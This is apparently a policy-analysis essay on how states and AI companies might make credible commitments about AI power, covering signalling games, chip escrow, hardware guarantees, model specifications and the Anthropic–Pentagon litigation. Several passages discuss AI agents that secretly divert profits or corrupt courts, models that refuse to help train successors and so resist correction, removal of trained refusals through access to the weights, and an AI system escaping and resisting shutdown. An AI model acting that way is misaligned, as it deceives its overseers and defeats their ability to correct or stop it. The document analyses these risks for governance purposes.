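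One remedy is to hand over power instead of a promise about how to use it. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson explain the spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Britain this way. The poor could threaten revolution only now and then, so they had no reason to believe that the rich would keep sharing wealth once the threat had passed. The vote gave the poor a share in later decisions. Levinson asks why people too weak to keep a benefit should be strong enough to keep the vote. Part of the answer is in his own list of mechanisms. Politicians soon come to depend on new voters, while a cash payment creates few allies with any power.

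A power that falls behind in AI would be in the declining state's position if its rival's lead could become overwhelming within a year or two. Even a generous offer to share the gains later would be worth little to it, and it would have reason to use whatever strength it still had. A slower race would leave more room for a bargain, as would giving the weaker power a share of the gains in advance, in a form the winner could not easily take back.

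## Devices proposed to make AI commitments hold

A country about to fall far behind in AI may attack while it still can, because it has no reason to trust a rival that will soon be able to break its promises safely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a scenario in which AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, or in which its rivals fear this. They look for ways the United States could convince those rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states.

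The United States would accept limits to avoid a war while it is gaining its advantage. Unlike insurance, this motive for self-restraint holds even if the country is certain never to be weak again. Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests because a war against a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if America won. But the motive disappears once the United States has secured its advantage, because nobody can start a preventive war against a country that has already won. Something other than the original fear then has to keep the promise in force.

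Rivals may not need complete reassurance. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it to dominate them. A rival that gave each of these a one-in-two chance, assuming the ones before it, would see a one-in-eight chance of disaster, and a modest signal might be enough to keep it from attacking. Rivals who expect to catch up also need a US promise to last only until they do.

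### Who pays for a signal, and when

A costly signal is an act whose cost makes it informative to others or changes the actor's later incentives. The political scientist Kai Quek distinguished four kinds in 2021, which Patell and Guest apply to restraint.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Does keeping the promise spare it the cost? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if it broke its word |
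| Sunk cost | At once | No | Money spent on research into making AI models follow rules |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The yearly upkeep of that research |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, because it recovers what it paid | A deposit that it forfeits if it attacks |

The paper's appendices test these signals in a game between State A, which is about to win the race, and State B, which is about to lose it. A is either restrained, meaning it gains nothing from exploiting B, or aggressive. Only A knows which. A first chooses a signal, and B then decides whether to start a war. If B waits, A wins the race and decides whether to exploit B.

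Suppose a war costs each side 20 units, exploitation costs B 100 and gains an aggressive A 50, and peace is worth 0 to both. The game is from the paper, but these numbers are not. Without a signal, B should attack only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A is aggressive.

If A makes a pledge and would lose 50 by breaking it, even an aggressive A gains nothing by doing so, and B can safely wait. An aggressive A will make the same pledge, because otherwise it faces a war, so B learns nothing about A's character from the pledge. The pledge works by changing what A will want to do later. If A would lose only 40 by breaking it, an aggressive A would make the pledge, win the race, exploit B and still gain 10.

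Sunk costs do not change A's later choices. Neither do instalments, because A owes them whatever it does. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive A would pay up to 70, because it would also get to exploit B. An aggressive A can therefore imitate any payment that a restrained A is willing to make. In an ordinary crisis, costly signals can work because a country that does not want to fight will not pay to look willing. When the signal is meant to show restraint, however, an aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one does.

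A deposit of 50 that A recovers only if it leaves B alone works much like the pledge. An aggressive A can pay it too, but then has no reason to attack. Unlike a pledge, a deposit doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish A for lying. But in this game, A also loses the deposit if B attacks anyway.

Whether A makes a promise can reveal its character in one special case. Suppose an aggressive A fears that B will catch up if left alone, and counts this as a loss of at least 20. If A would lose 70 or more by breaking the promise, it would rather fight now than make the promise, so refusing would reveal that it is aggressive.

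Penalties this large are hard to find in practice. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the United States seems to gain from it. Other governments usually punish a country that breaks its word by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little if that country no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think such a country would still lose something by cheating, because it might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this is enough on its own.

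### When intentions change

The game assumes that A's character stays the same, but a new government may take over, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem. It makes even a sincere promise hard to believe, because nobody in government today has experienced that much power.

In their version of the game, a restrained A becomes aggressive before it wins with probability p. B then expects to lose p × 100 by waiting, so with the numbers above it attacks if p is more than 20%. The formula assumes that the new leaders would find exploitation worthwhile despite the penalty. A penalty of 50 would still deter leaders who value dominance at 50, so the change in leadership matters only if the new leaders value it at more than 50. If there were a 25% chance of leaders who valued dominance at 80, B would expect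 to lose 25 by waiting, so it would attack. The penalty therefore has to deter the most ambitious government that might plausibly be in office when the United States wins.

Patell and Guest suggest ways to make such changes less likely or easier to notice. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint and use regular diplomacy to give rivals fresh evidence of its aims. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, a surprise attack intended to prevent retaliation.

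A law of this kind would need careful wording. An unsuccessful bill from 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert action raises a similar problem, because existing law lets a president tell only eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or sometimes delay telling Congress at all. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

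### Deposits and automatic penalties

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest propose an escrow arrangement in which the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it trampled a rival. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government would wait until then to act. They therefore suggest a deposit that the country can use without ever taking it back, such as a large stock of AI chips in a place it does not control. Americans could run models on the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

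The right size for the deposit is hard to determine because a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. The deposit could increase as the economy grows, or it could consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips, by contrast, lose value as better ones appear. The United States could keep each new generation at home and train its strongest models there, leaving the host with older chips, which the United States could lose without much harm.

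The host also has to recognise a breach, and after a covert cyberattack it might not know for months who was responsible. A country strong enough to overwhelm a great power might take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and its victim at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. The arrangement also gives the host leverage, since it could threaten to keep the chips in an unrelated dispute.

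A machine could impose the penalty instead, for example by cutting the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest's closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty needed other states to apply it. A machine that cut the power would not depend on other states, but an enemy could disable American forces by faking evidence of an American attack.

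### Rules written into the models

A country can give stronger reassurance by making itself unable to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States would make a sacrifice as soon as it gave up the relevant abilities, and would keep losing any useful research they might have made possible. An aggressive state could not give a genuine guarantee and still be able to attack, but it might give a fake one.

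One type of guarantee would apply to weapons. An "active shield", an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It has to determine who attacked first, though both its owner and its enemies have reasons to deceive it. A missile that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location. Rivals would still need to know that the United States had no ordinary missiles hidden elsewhere or under construction.

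Another type of device would apply to the AI systems that might design or direct the weapons. A *model specification*, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. The United States could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents, and developers could train their models to refuse any request to help violate that sovereignty.

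This would be useful evidence of current intentions even if officials could later remove the rule, but it would be far from a guarantee. Users have repeatedly got models to do things that developers had forbidden. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also undo this kind of training cheaply. A rival would therefore have to check the copy the American military was using and be sure there was no secret model elsewhere. A model that refused all military work might still make a scientific discovery that people could turn into a weapon without its help.

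The guarantee would also have to carry over to each new model. AI systems already help to build their successors, so a model that respected sovereignty might help to train one that did not. Patell and Guest consider having each model refuse to work on a successor unless the successor carried the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and dangerous even if it worked. Developers need to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this device would, by design, make that harder. Someone could also use it to make bad principles permanent.

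### Rules built into the chips

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the rules into the hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitored its work. This processor could prove what the chip had done, or block a forbidden job, such as training a very large model that had not passed safety checks.

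In the strictest version, the processor would accept new rules only if every member of a group of major states had signed them cryptographically. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority could extend it if the group failed to agree on a replacement. A government could not release itself by changing its mind, which partly answers Hobbes. A state that could make its own chips might leave the agreement by producing chips without these restrictions, but this would take time, and the others could respond.

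Chips could support different kinds of promises. A *sovereignty guarantee* would let the leading state move ahead as long as it did not threaten the survival of others, while a *balance-of-power guarantee* would stop it from getting too far ahead, perhaps by capping its computing power or making it share its best models. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer the first and lagging states the second. Under a sovereignty guarantee alone, a lagging state might be much poorer and weaker by the time someone invented a weapon the agreement's drafters had not foreseen, so it has a reason to demand a balance of power while it still has some influence.

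A chip can measure how much computation a job uses, but whether the job is harmful often depends on how people use the result. A chip could hardly detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs. Limits on computing power also weaken over time, because better algorithms let later models do more with the same chips.

Inspectors would have to look for stockpiles of ordinary chips and for protected chips that somebody had altered. If they examined one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. But a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, and they would have only a 0.1% chance of catching that device.

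In the worst failure, one government would discover how to disable the second processors in its own chips while its rivals' chips remained restricted. It could then refuse to sign any change that would lift those restrictions. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement in which chips only prove what they have done may be more stable than one in which they enforce the rules. Under such an agreement, a side that noticed the other cheating could immediately stop complying.

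By one estimate, two rivals could both have reason to keep an agreement under fairly ordinary conditions. In the example given, each rival values victory about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and has at most a 75% chance of winning if it cheats first. A 10% risk that the renewed race would end in catastrophe could then be enough to stop both from cheating.

That conclusion depends heavily on how much cheating helps. In a simplified version of the calculation, where defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, the risk of catastrophe has to be about 11% to deter a side with a 75% chance of winning. If cheating made victory certain, the risk would have to be 33%. The hardware would therefore have to detect cheating before the cheating gave anyone a large lead. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

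### Balanced growth and a shared enforcer

Fin Moorhouse's paper for Forethought proposes ways to keep two great powers evenly matched so that neither can safely cheat. Under balanced growth, each would expand in proportion to the other and retaliate against small violations. This would require that each power can see the other's capabilities, that both care enough about future cooperation, and that no single violation can be decisive.

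Cold War arms control also depended on verification and mutual vulnerability. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to check compliance with some agreements, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. Two AI powers might likewise leave each other some way to disable their systems. But the technologies that would let one side pull ahead could be easier to hide than missiles. If a cheating state could double its capabilities every six months while its rival stood still, a year of concealment would quadruple its capabilities relative to its rival's.

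Balanced growth would also make staged renegotiation safer. A temporary agreement is risky because the stronger side can dictate the next one, but two powers that had grown at a similar pace would still be roughly equal when each stage ended.

Each side could also give AI systems authority to punish violations even when its leaders would rather back down. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, intended to ensure nuclear retaliation after a first strike, was a crude version of this. An AI system might respond to a small violation with a small penalty, or damage its own country's assets if that country broke the agreement. The other side would still have to verify that the system would impose these penalties, which would mean inspecting a rival's software rather than observing its capabilities.

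Forethought's most ambitious proposal is for the United States and China to jointly build a military force strong enough to deter either from breaking the agreement. AI systems designed by both countries would control it. Moorhouse recognises that whoever captured such a force would win everything, which is one reason a world police force has never been feasible. He argues that AI could reduce this danger because the two sides could, in principle, make the controlling systems tamper-proof and easy to verify.

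This assumes a great deal. Patell and Guest consider reliable behaviour and verification unsolved problems for model specifications, and the two powers would need to solve both before they could safely arm the enforcer. The enforcer would also have to keep up with the two powers' improving technology. If they upgraded it, each upgrade would be a chance to capture it. If it upgraded itself, they would have to trust changes that perhaps neither of them understood. To deter the stronger power, the enforcer would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage of its own.

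The powers could instead become dependent on each other. Early members of what is now the European Union merged their trade and competition policies, and some later merged their currencies, partly to make conflict less thinkable. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2025 that major powers develop frontier AI together. This would leave less for either side to win alone, but the powers would have to begin while each still needed the other. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of these arrangements would work, but is more hopeful than not.

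### Making victory worth less

Sharing the gains from AI can also reduce the temptation to cheat or rush. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. A company could sign it while such profits were still hypothetical, and would owe nothing unless it earned them.

Tan (2025, revised in May 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies how sharing would affect two developers racing to deploy advanced AI. The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and costs I to deploy. If it is unsafe, the resulting catastrophe costs each side D. The developer that waits receives a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

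first to deploy = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer that believes its rival is about to deploy faces the same expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it deploys first or second, so that harm does not affect its choice. It prefers to go first when V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however bad the catastrophe would be.

In an invented example, a system has a 90% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000. Without sharing, each developer prefers to go first once the system is worth about 11, even though its expected payoff from deploying is negative until the system is worth about 122. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the lower value would stay at about 11 and the upper would rise to about 233, so a greater danger widens the region.

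Sharing closes the region when S reaches

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

In the example, this share is about 48%. A 10% share would do little because each developer would still want to deploy first at about 14, even though deployment would not be worthwhile until about 136. In Forethought's race between great powers, a promise of 10% was much more valuable because a cautious loser cared most about its first few units. The developers in this model are indifferent to risk, so sharing stops the rush only by making second place almost as good as first.

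The windfall clause would not necessarily remove the incentive to rush. Its purpose was to distribute the benefits of AI for the common good, and a losing developer would get little of the money if it went to the public. To remove the incentive, the winner would have to pay a large share to the rival it had beaten.

Tan also considers requiring developers to post money before deployment, which they would forfeit if they deployed without independent safety certification. Only the developer that goes first would bear this cost, so the danger no longer cancels out. For that developer to wait as long as is best for both, the liability would have to be 2D, twice the loss a catastrophe would cause each side. Nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but a smaller amount could still delay unsafe deployment and might be enough for less severe accidents.

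The danger cancels out only because the model assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts it with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, in which the two sides decide before the race whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if a disaster would be harmful enough. Fear of catastrophe may therefore help rivals reach an agreement but do little to slow them once each stops believing that the other will keep it.

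His model also assumes that the winner pays. The payment, S, is built into the payoffs, so the winner cannot choose to keep the money.

### Agents that obey the law

Courts could enforce a profit-sharing contract between companies, but advanced AI might help a company evade the courts. O'Keefe has argued that promises about what happens after advanced AI arrives will therefore be hard to believe unless AI agents (systems that act on someone's behalf) obey the law. States and companies can keep an agreement only if the agents acting for them carry it out.

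Suppose two leading developers agree to follow the same safety measures and share their profits. One of them then builds an AI agent to make as much money as possible for its shareholders. The agent could set up a second agent that secretly earned money and sent it straight to the shareholders. Because the money would bypass the company, the other developer would struggle to claim a share even if it found out. The first agent might also corrupt the courts or make a lawsuit too expensive to pursue.

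O'Keefe suggests that both companies agree to use only law-following agents and tell those agents to treat themselves as bound by the contract. A neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, would check how each company had trained its agents. Neither company could use AI in a legal dispute unless the other had equal access to it, and any ambiguity in the contract would be interpreted in favour of tighter limits on the agents. These measures would block some of the easiest ways to cheat, though he does not claim they would prevent all cheating.

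The proposal suits companies better than governments because a company cannot rewrite the law that its agents obey. If a government repealed its promise, an agent that followed only domestic law would help it break the agreement. Patell and Guest mention a related proposal for AI that follows treaties. Such an AI could still refuse to help after the repeal, but other countries would have to verify that the government could not retrain its agents or replace them with ones that obeyed it.

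## Whether AI developers expect to become weaker

A leading AI company has a selfish reason to want these devices only if it thinks it may one day be the weaker side. It could lose power to a rival, the state, its own investors or future managers, or its own AI systems. A device that protects it from one of these may be useless against another.

### Losing the lead to a rival

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each language model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, becoming the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which makes it sound as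 if no company could keep it.

In a recount from Epoch's table, however, seven of the 17 were OpenAI models overtaking other OpenAI models. Two more came out on the same day, 5 February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's slightly stronger GPT-5.3 Codex both passed an earlier OpenAI model. Excluding that day, the lead passed between companies eight times, with OpenAI losing it four times and regaining it four times.

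| OpenAI lost the lead | New leader | OpenAI regained it | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | 11 December 2025 | 23 |

OpenAI was therefore behind for about a fifth of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. The lead may have changed a ninth time at the end of that period. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, but ProPakistani reported a version of the index in which Fable 5 led by a point. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, including some that are well within the margin of error.

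Another measure shows even smaller gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. The ratings are modeled on chess ratings, where a 22-point gap means voters would prefer the top company's answer to the fourth company's about 53% of the time. OpenAI came fourth, though it led Epoch's index that month.

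The companies have different reasons to want rules that bind whoever leads, because their records differ. In the simple model of retaliation between parties, with the next period worth 0.9 times the present one, a company that expects to be behind a fifth of the time will keep a rule only if the protection is at least 4.6 times as large as the restriction. Anthropic led for about 15% of the period on record. If it expected that to continue, it would accept a rule even if the restriction were three times as large as the protection.

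But a company that drops to second place for three weeks still has its customers, and the new leader can't give it orders. It would be more seriously weakened if a rival could use much better AI to take its business, or refuse to sell it tools it needed. Competition law would give it some protection, as would a duty on the leader to offer rivals access to its models or a share of its profits. Companies that expect to trail have reason to want such rules now, but OpenAI has much less reason to, unless it thinks it might lose the lead and never get it back.

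### When a lead might last

That could happen if AI systems take over the research that improves them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by June the company's main constraint was how fast people could review what Claude had written.

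The Decoder reported that Anthropic described three possible futures that month. Progress might stall, which Anthropic thought unlikely because it saw no sign of a slowdown. People might keep control of the direction of research while a company of 100 people did the work of 10,000 or more, and Anthropic believes it is on this path. Or AI systems might improve themselves without people.

Automation alone does not make a lead last, because rivals can automate too. What matters is whether progress feeds on itself, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for this. They measure a company's algorithms by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of capability. An improvement in algorithms affects the search for the next one in two ways. It may make further discoveries easier or harder to find, and it produces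 more capable AI, which helps with the search. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another:

total elasticity = direct effect + (algorithms' effect on capability × capability's effect on research)

If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises as the algorithms improve, even if the company adds no staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

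A company's lead shrinks over time if the total elasticity is below the same threshold and grows if it is above it, although this inference and the following numbers are not from the paper. Suppose two companies have the same staff and chips, but one starts with algorithms twice as efficient as the other's. By the time the follower's algorithms have become four times as efficient as they were at the start, the leader's will be about 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's if the elasticity is 0.5, still twice as efficient if it is 1, and nearly six times as efficient if it is 1.5.

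Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate, from how much AI reportedly speeds up engineers, that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Acceleration is therefore probably not self-sustaining yet. The gain has been rising, but it might stop if companies run short of human judgement, data or chips for experiments. A follower can also hire the leader's staff, copy its methods or buy more chips, which the two-company example rules out.

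If developers believe these estimates, they have a reason to bargain soon. Nobody can yet count on a permanent lead, so even the current leader has reason to want protection in case it falls behind. Once one company's research became self-accelerating, that company would have less need for protection, while its rivals would need it more. But the prospect of permanent defeat also makes winning more valuable, so a company may race harder, as governments in close elections have interfered with the courts.

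### Losing to the state

The US government already has power over Anthropic, so the company does not have to predict that it will. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. That September, by Anthropic's account, it demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

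Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he accepted that the military, not private companies, should make operational decisions. He also argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" a demand for unrestricted access.

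The government's response went far beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually associated with foreign adversaries. They ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

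The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the appeals court weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

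The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation before her. The statute in her case requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a supplier openly enforcing the terms of its contract did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and called the record it submitted to justify its actions "slim".

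On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The statute behind the designation covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not think the statute required a bad motive. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly holds the government to agreed limits does not pose the sort of danger the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court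 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

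### Whether the dispute gives developers a reason to want limits on government

The dispute gives any developer that sells to the government a reason to want clearer legal limits on the government's power. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is a litigant's description, but other companies seem to share the concern. In April, trade associations filed a brief on Anthropic's side (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). The two rulings also show which limits developers could seek. The word "adversary" protected Anthropic in California. The statute in the Washington case already provides for notice and a chance to respond, but The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic's petition accuses the secretary of bypassing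 both and the majority of treating the lapses as harmless. Developers could therefore ask for a law that cancels any designation made without these steps.

But competitors have mixed motives. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" can take the business that Anthropic loses, and would need the legal limit only if it later refused a demand itself. Companies that depend on government contracts may also be reluctant to oppose the government publicly.

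A developer that seeks limits on the government binds itself only if it accepts a check in return, as Anthropic did in its draft bill. Asking a court to limit the government is not self-binding, because the developer gives up none of its own freedom.

The September ruling also creates a problem for safeguards built into models. Anthropic's two restrictions limited what the government could do with Claude, and the majority treated Anthropic's power to impose them as the security risk. A developer that trained its models to respect other countries' sovereignty, as some researchers have proposed, could face the same objection unless the government had asked for the rule. Developers that want to keep such restrictions may need a law protecting the restrictions.

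### Losing control of the company

Control of a company can also pass to one of its founders, to investors or to the managers they appoint. OpenAI's founders were arguing about this in 2017, when it was a small non-profit laboratory and they were negotiating a new structure. Elon Musk, a co-founder, feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In an email to Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said they shared his fear and that it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", especially when they could choose a different one. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) quotes the email.

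Brockman and Sutskever's email is unusually direct evidence that people building AI expected to be weak later. None of the founders knew who would control the technology, and Brockman and Sutskever still had some bargaining power because the laboratory needed their work. But they were asking for a check on Musk, not on themselves. The email shows why founders may want limits on one another, but it provides little evidence about whether someone who already has control would accept such limits.

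In the essay, a professor of political economy argues that present arrangements would not survive a change of control. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic. But the company writes, interprets and enforces the constitution, and can rewrite it at any time. The professor compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, an enlightened king whose values did not bind his successors. A stock market listing, a hostile takeover or a new chief executive could likewise end Anthropic's good intentions.

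As a first step, Free Systems proposes an outside board of five to seven members. The board could delay any release for 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. This would be a real check if the company could not dismiss the members or rewrite their powers. The company could also agree to a board only if OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted equivalent ones.

Founders who want such a board have good reason to set it up early, because they have the most control before they sell large numbers of shares and may need investors' consent afterwards. South Africa's last white government faced a similar deadline.

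But founders can choose other protections, and their choice shows what they want to protect. Shares with extra votes would keep a founder in charge even after investors owned most of the company. An outside board would protect the company's stated purpose but could overrule the founder. A founder who fears dismissal will prefer the shares, which are a form of entrenchment.

### Losing control to their own systems

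An independent court can limit the damage to a political party that loses an election, but no court could restore a developer's control over an AI system that had escaped and could resist being shut down. A check therefore has to prevent the loss of control. Outside testing before release could help, as could requiring developers to be able to correct or switch off their models, or setting an enforceable limit on the pace of research.

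The danger of losing control of an AI system gives the leader a reason for restraint even if no rival catches up. The company with the most capable system may be the first to find that it can't control it, so a longer lead does not make the company safer. A leader could use its lead to slow down, but it would lose that lead if rivals carried on. Anthropic has called for a global way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, in which each side can verify what the others are doing. Free Systems reports that Hassabis similarly said he would reconsider the pace of development if he knew his peers felt the same.

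A developer that takes this risk seriously has good reason to want a check now, as long as the check also applies to its rivals. If it thinks a rival will go ahead anyway, it may still prefer to go first.

### What executives have said and done

Executives often talk about how much power AI will create, but seldom about losing their own. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that ordinary corporate governance was probably not adequate for governing AI companies. Musk told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023 that the fate of civilisation was at stake. Such statements may be sincere, but they are about the world's future and do not predict that the speaker's company will fall behind. An executive who did expect decline would also have reason to keep quiet, because investors, customers and staff might leave.

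Conduct is better evidence when a developer stands to lose something by it. Anthropic risked a $200 million contract and much other business to keep two restrictions, then sued a government that could hurt it further. This shows that it cared more about those restrictions, or about its reputation for keeping them, than about good relations with the government. It doesn't show that Anthropic expected to become weaker, because it was resisting power the government already had.

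Other conduct suggests that developers do fear falling behind, but respond by trying to keep up. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September, but it is voluntary, so signing it is little evidence of what they would give up for protection.

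### Why a company's decline may not worry its chief executive

The person who decides whether a company accepts a check on its power may suffer much less than the company does if the company later becomes weak.

Personal wealth is one reason a chief executive might refuse an even split. Suppose that in Moorhouse's race for 10,000 units, she would keep 1,000 units (an invented figure) if her company lost, rather than 1, because she had already sold shares and bought other assets. At even odds, she would value the race at about 3,160 units instead of 100. She would refuse an even split once she thought her company had more than a 70% chance of winning. Without those other assets, she would accept one up to about 92.5%.

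She may also expect to leave before the company needs protection. In the retaliation model, a party with an even chance of being out of power keeps a rule if what it loses from the restriction is at most 0.82 times what it gains from the protection. If she also had a 15% chance of leaving each year, and stopped caring about the company once she left, that limit would fall to 0.62. Share options would make her even more willing to take risks, because they gain value when the company wins but cannot fall below zero when it loses.

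Investors and senior researchers may also have little reason to insist on checks that would protect their company if it fell behind. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies loses little when one overtakes another, and senior researchers can move to the company that wins. Staff and customers who cannot easily leave would benefit more from such checks, but they usually have no vote on them.

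A chief executive's position can also be less secure than the company's, because a board can dismiss a chief executive within a day, while a large company usually takes years to decline. A chief executive may therefore worry more about being dismissed than about the company falling behind, and resist an outside board that could protect everyone else at the company.

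## What AI developers have bound themselves to, and what happened when it became costly

AI companies have been promising to limit their own conduct since at least 2018, and several of those promises have since become hard to keep. The table compares what each company promised, who could enforce the promise, who could cancel it, and what happened when keeping it required a real sacrifice.

| Commitment | What it required | Who could enforce it | Who could cancel it | What happened under pressure |
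|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Stop competing with a safety-minded project close to AGI, and help it | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, within its 2025 agreements with two states | OpenAI has never invoked it |
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019) | Give the non-profit all returns above a limit | The non-profit; state attorneys general | The non-profit, if the attorneys general did not object | OpenAI removed it in 2025 |
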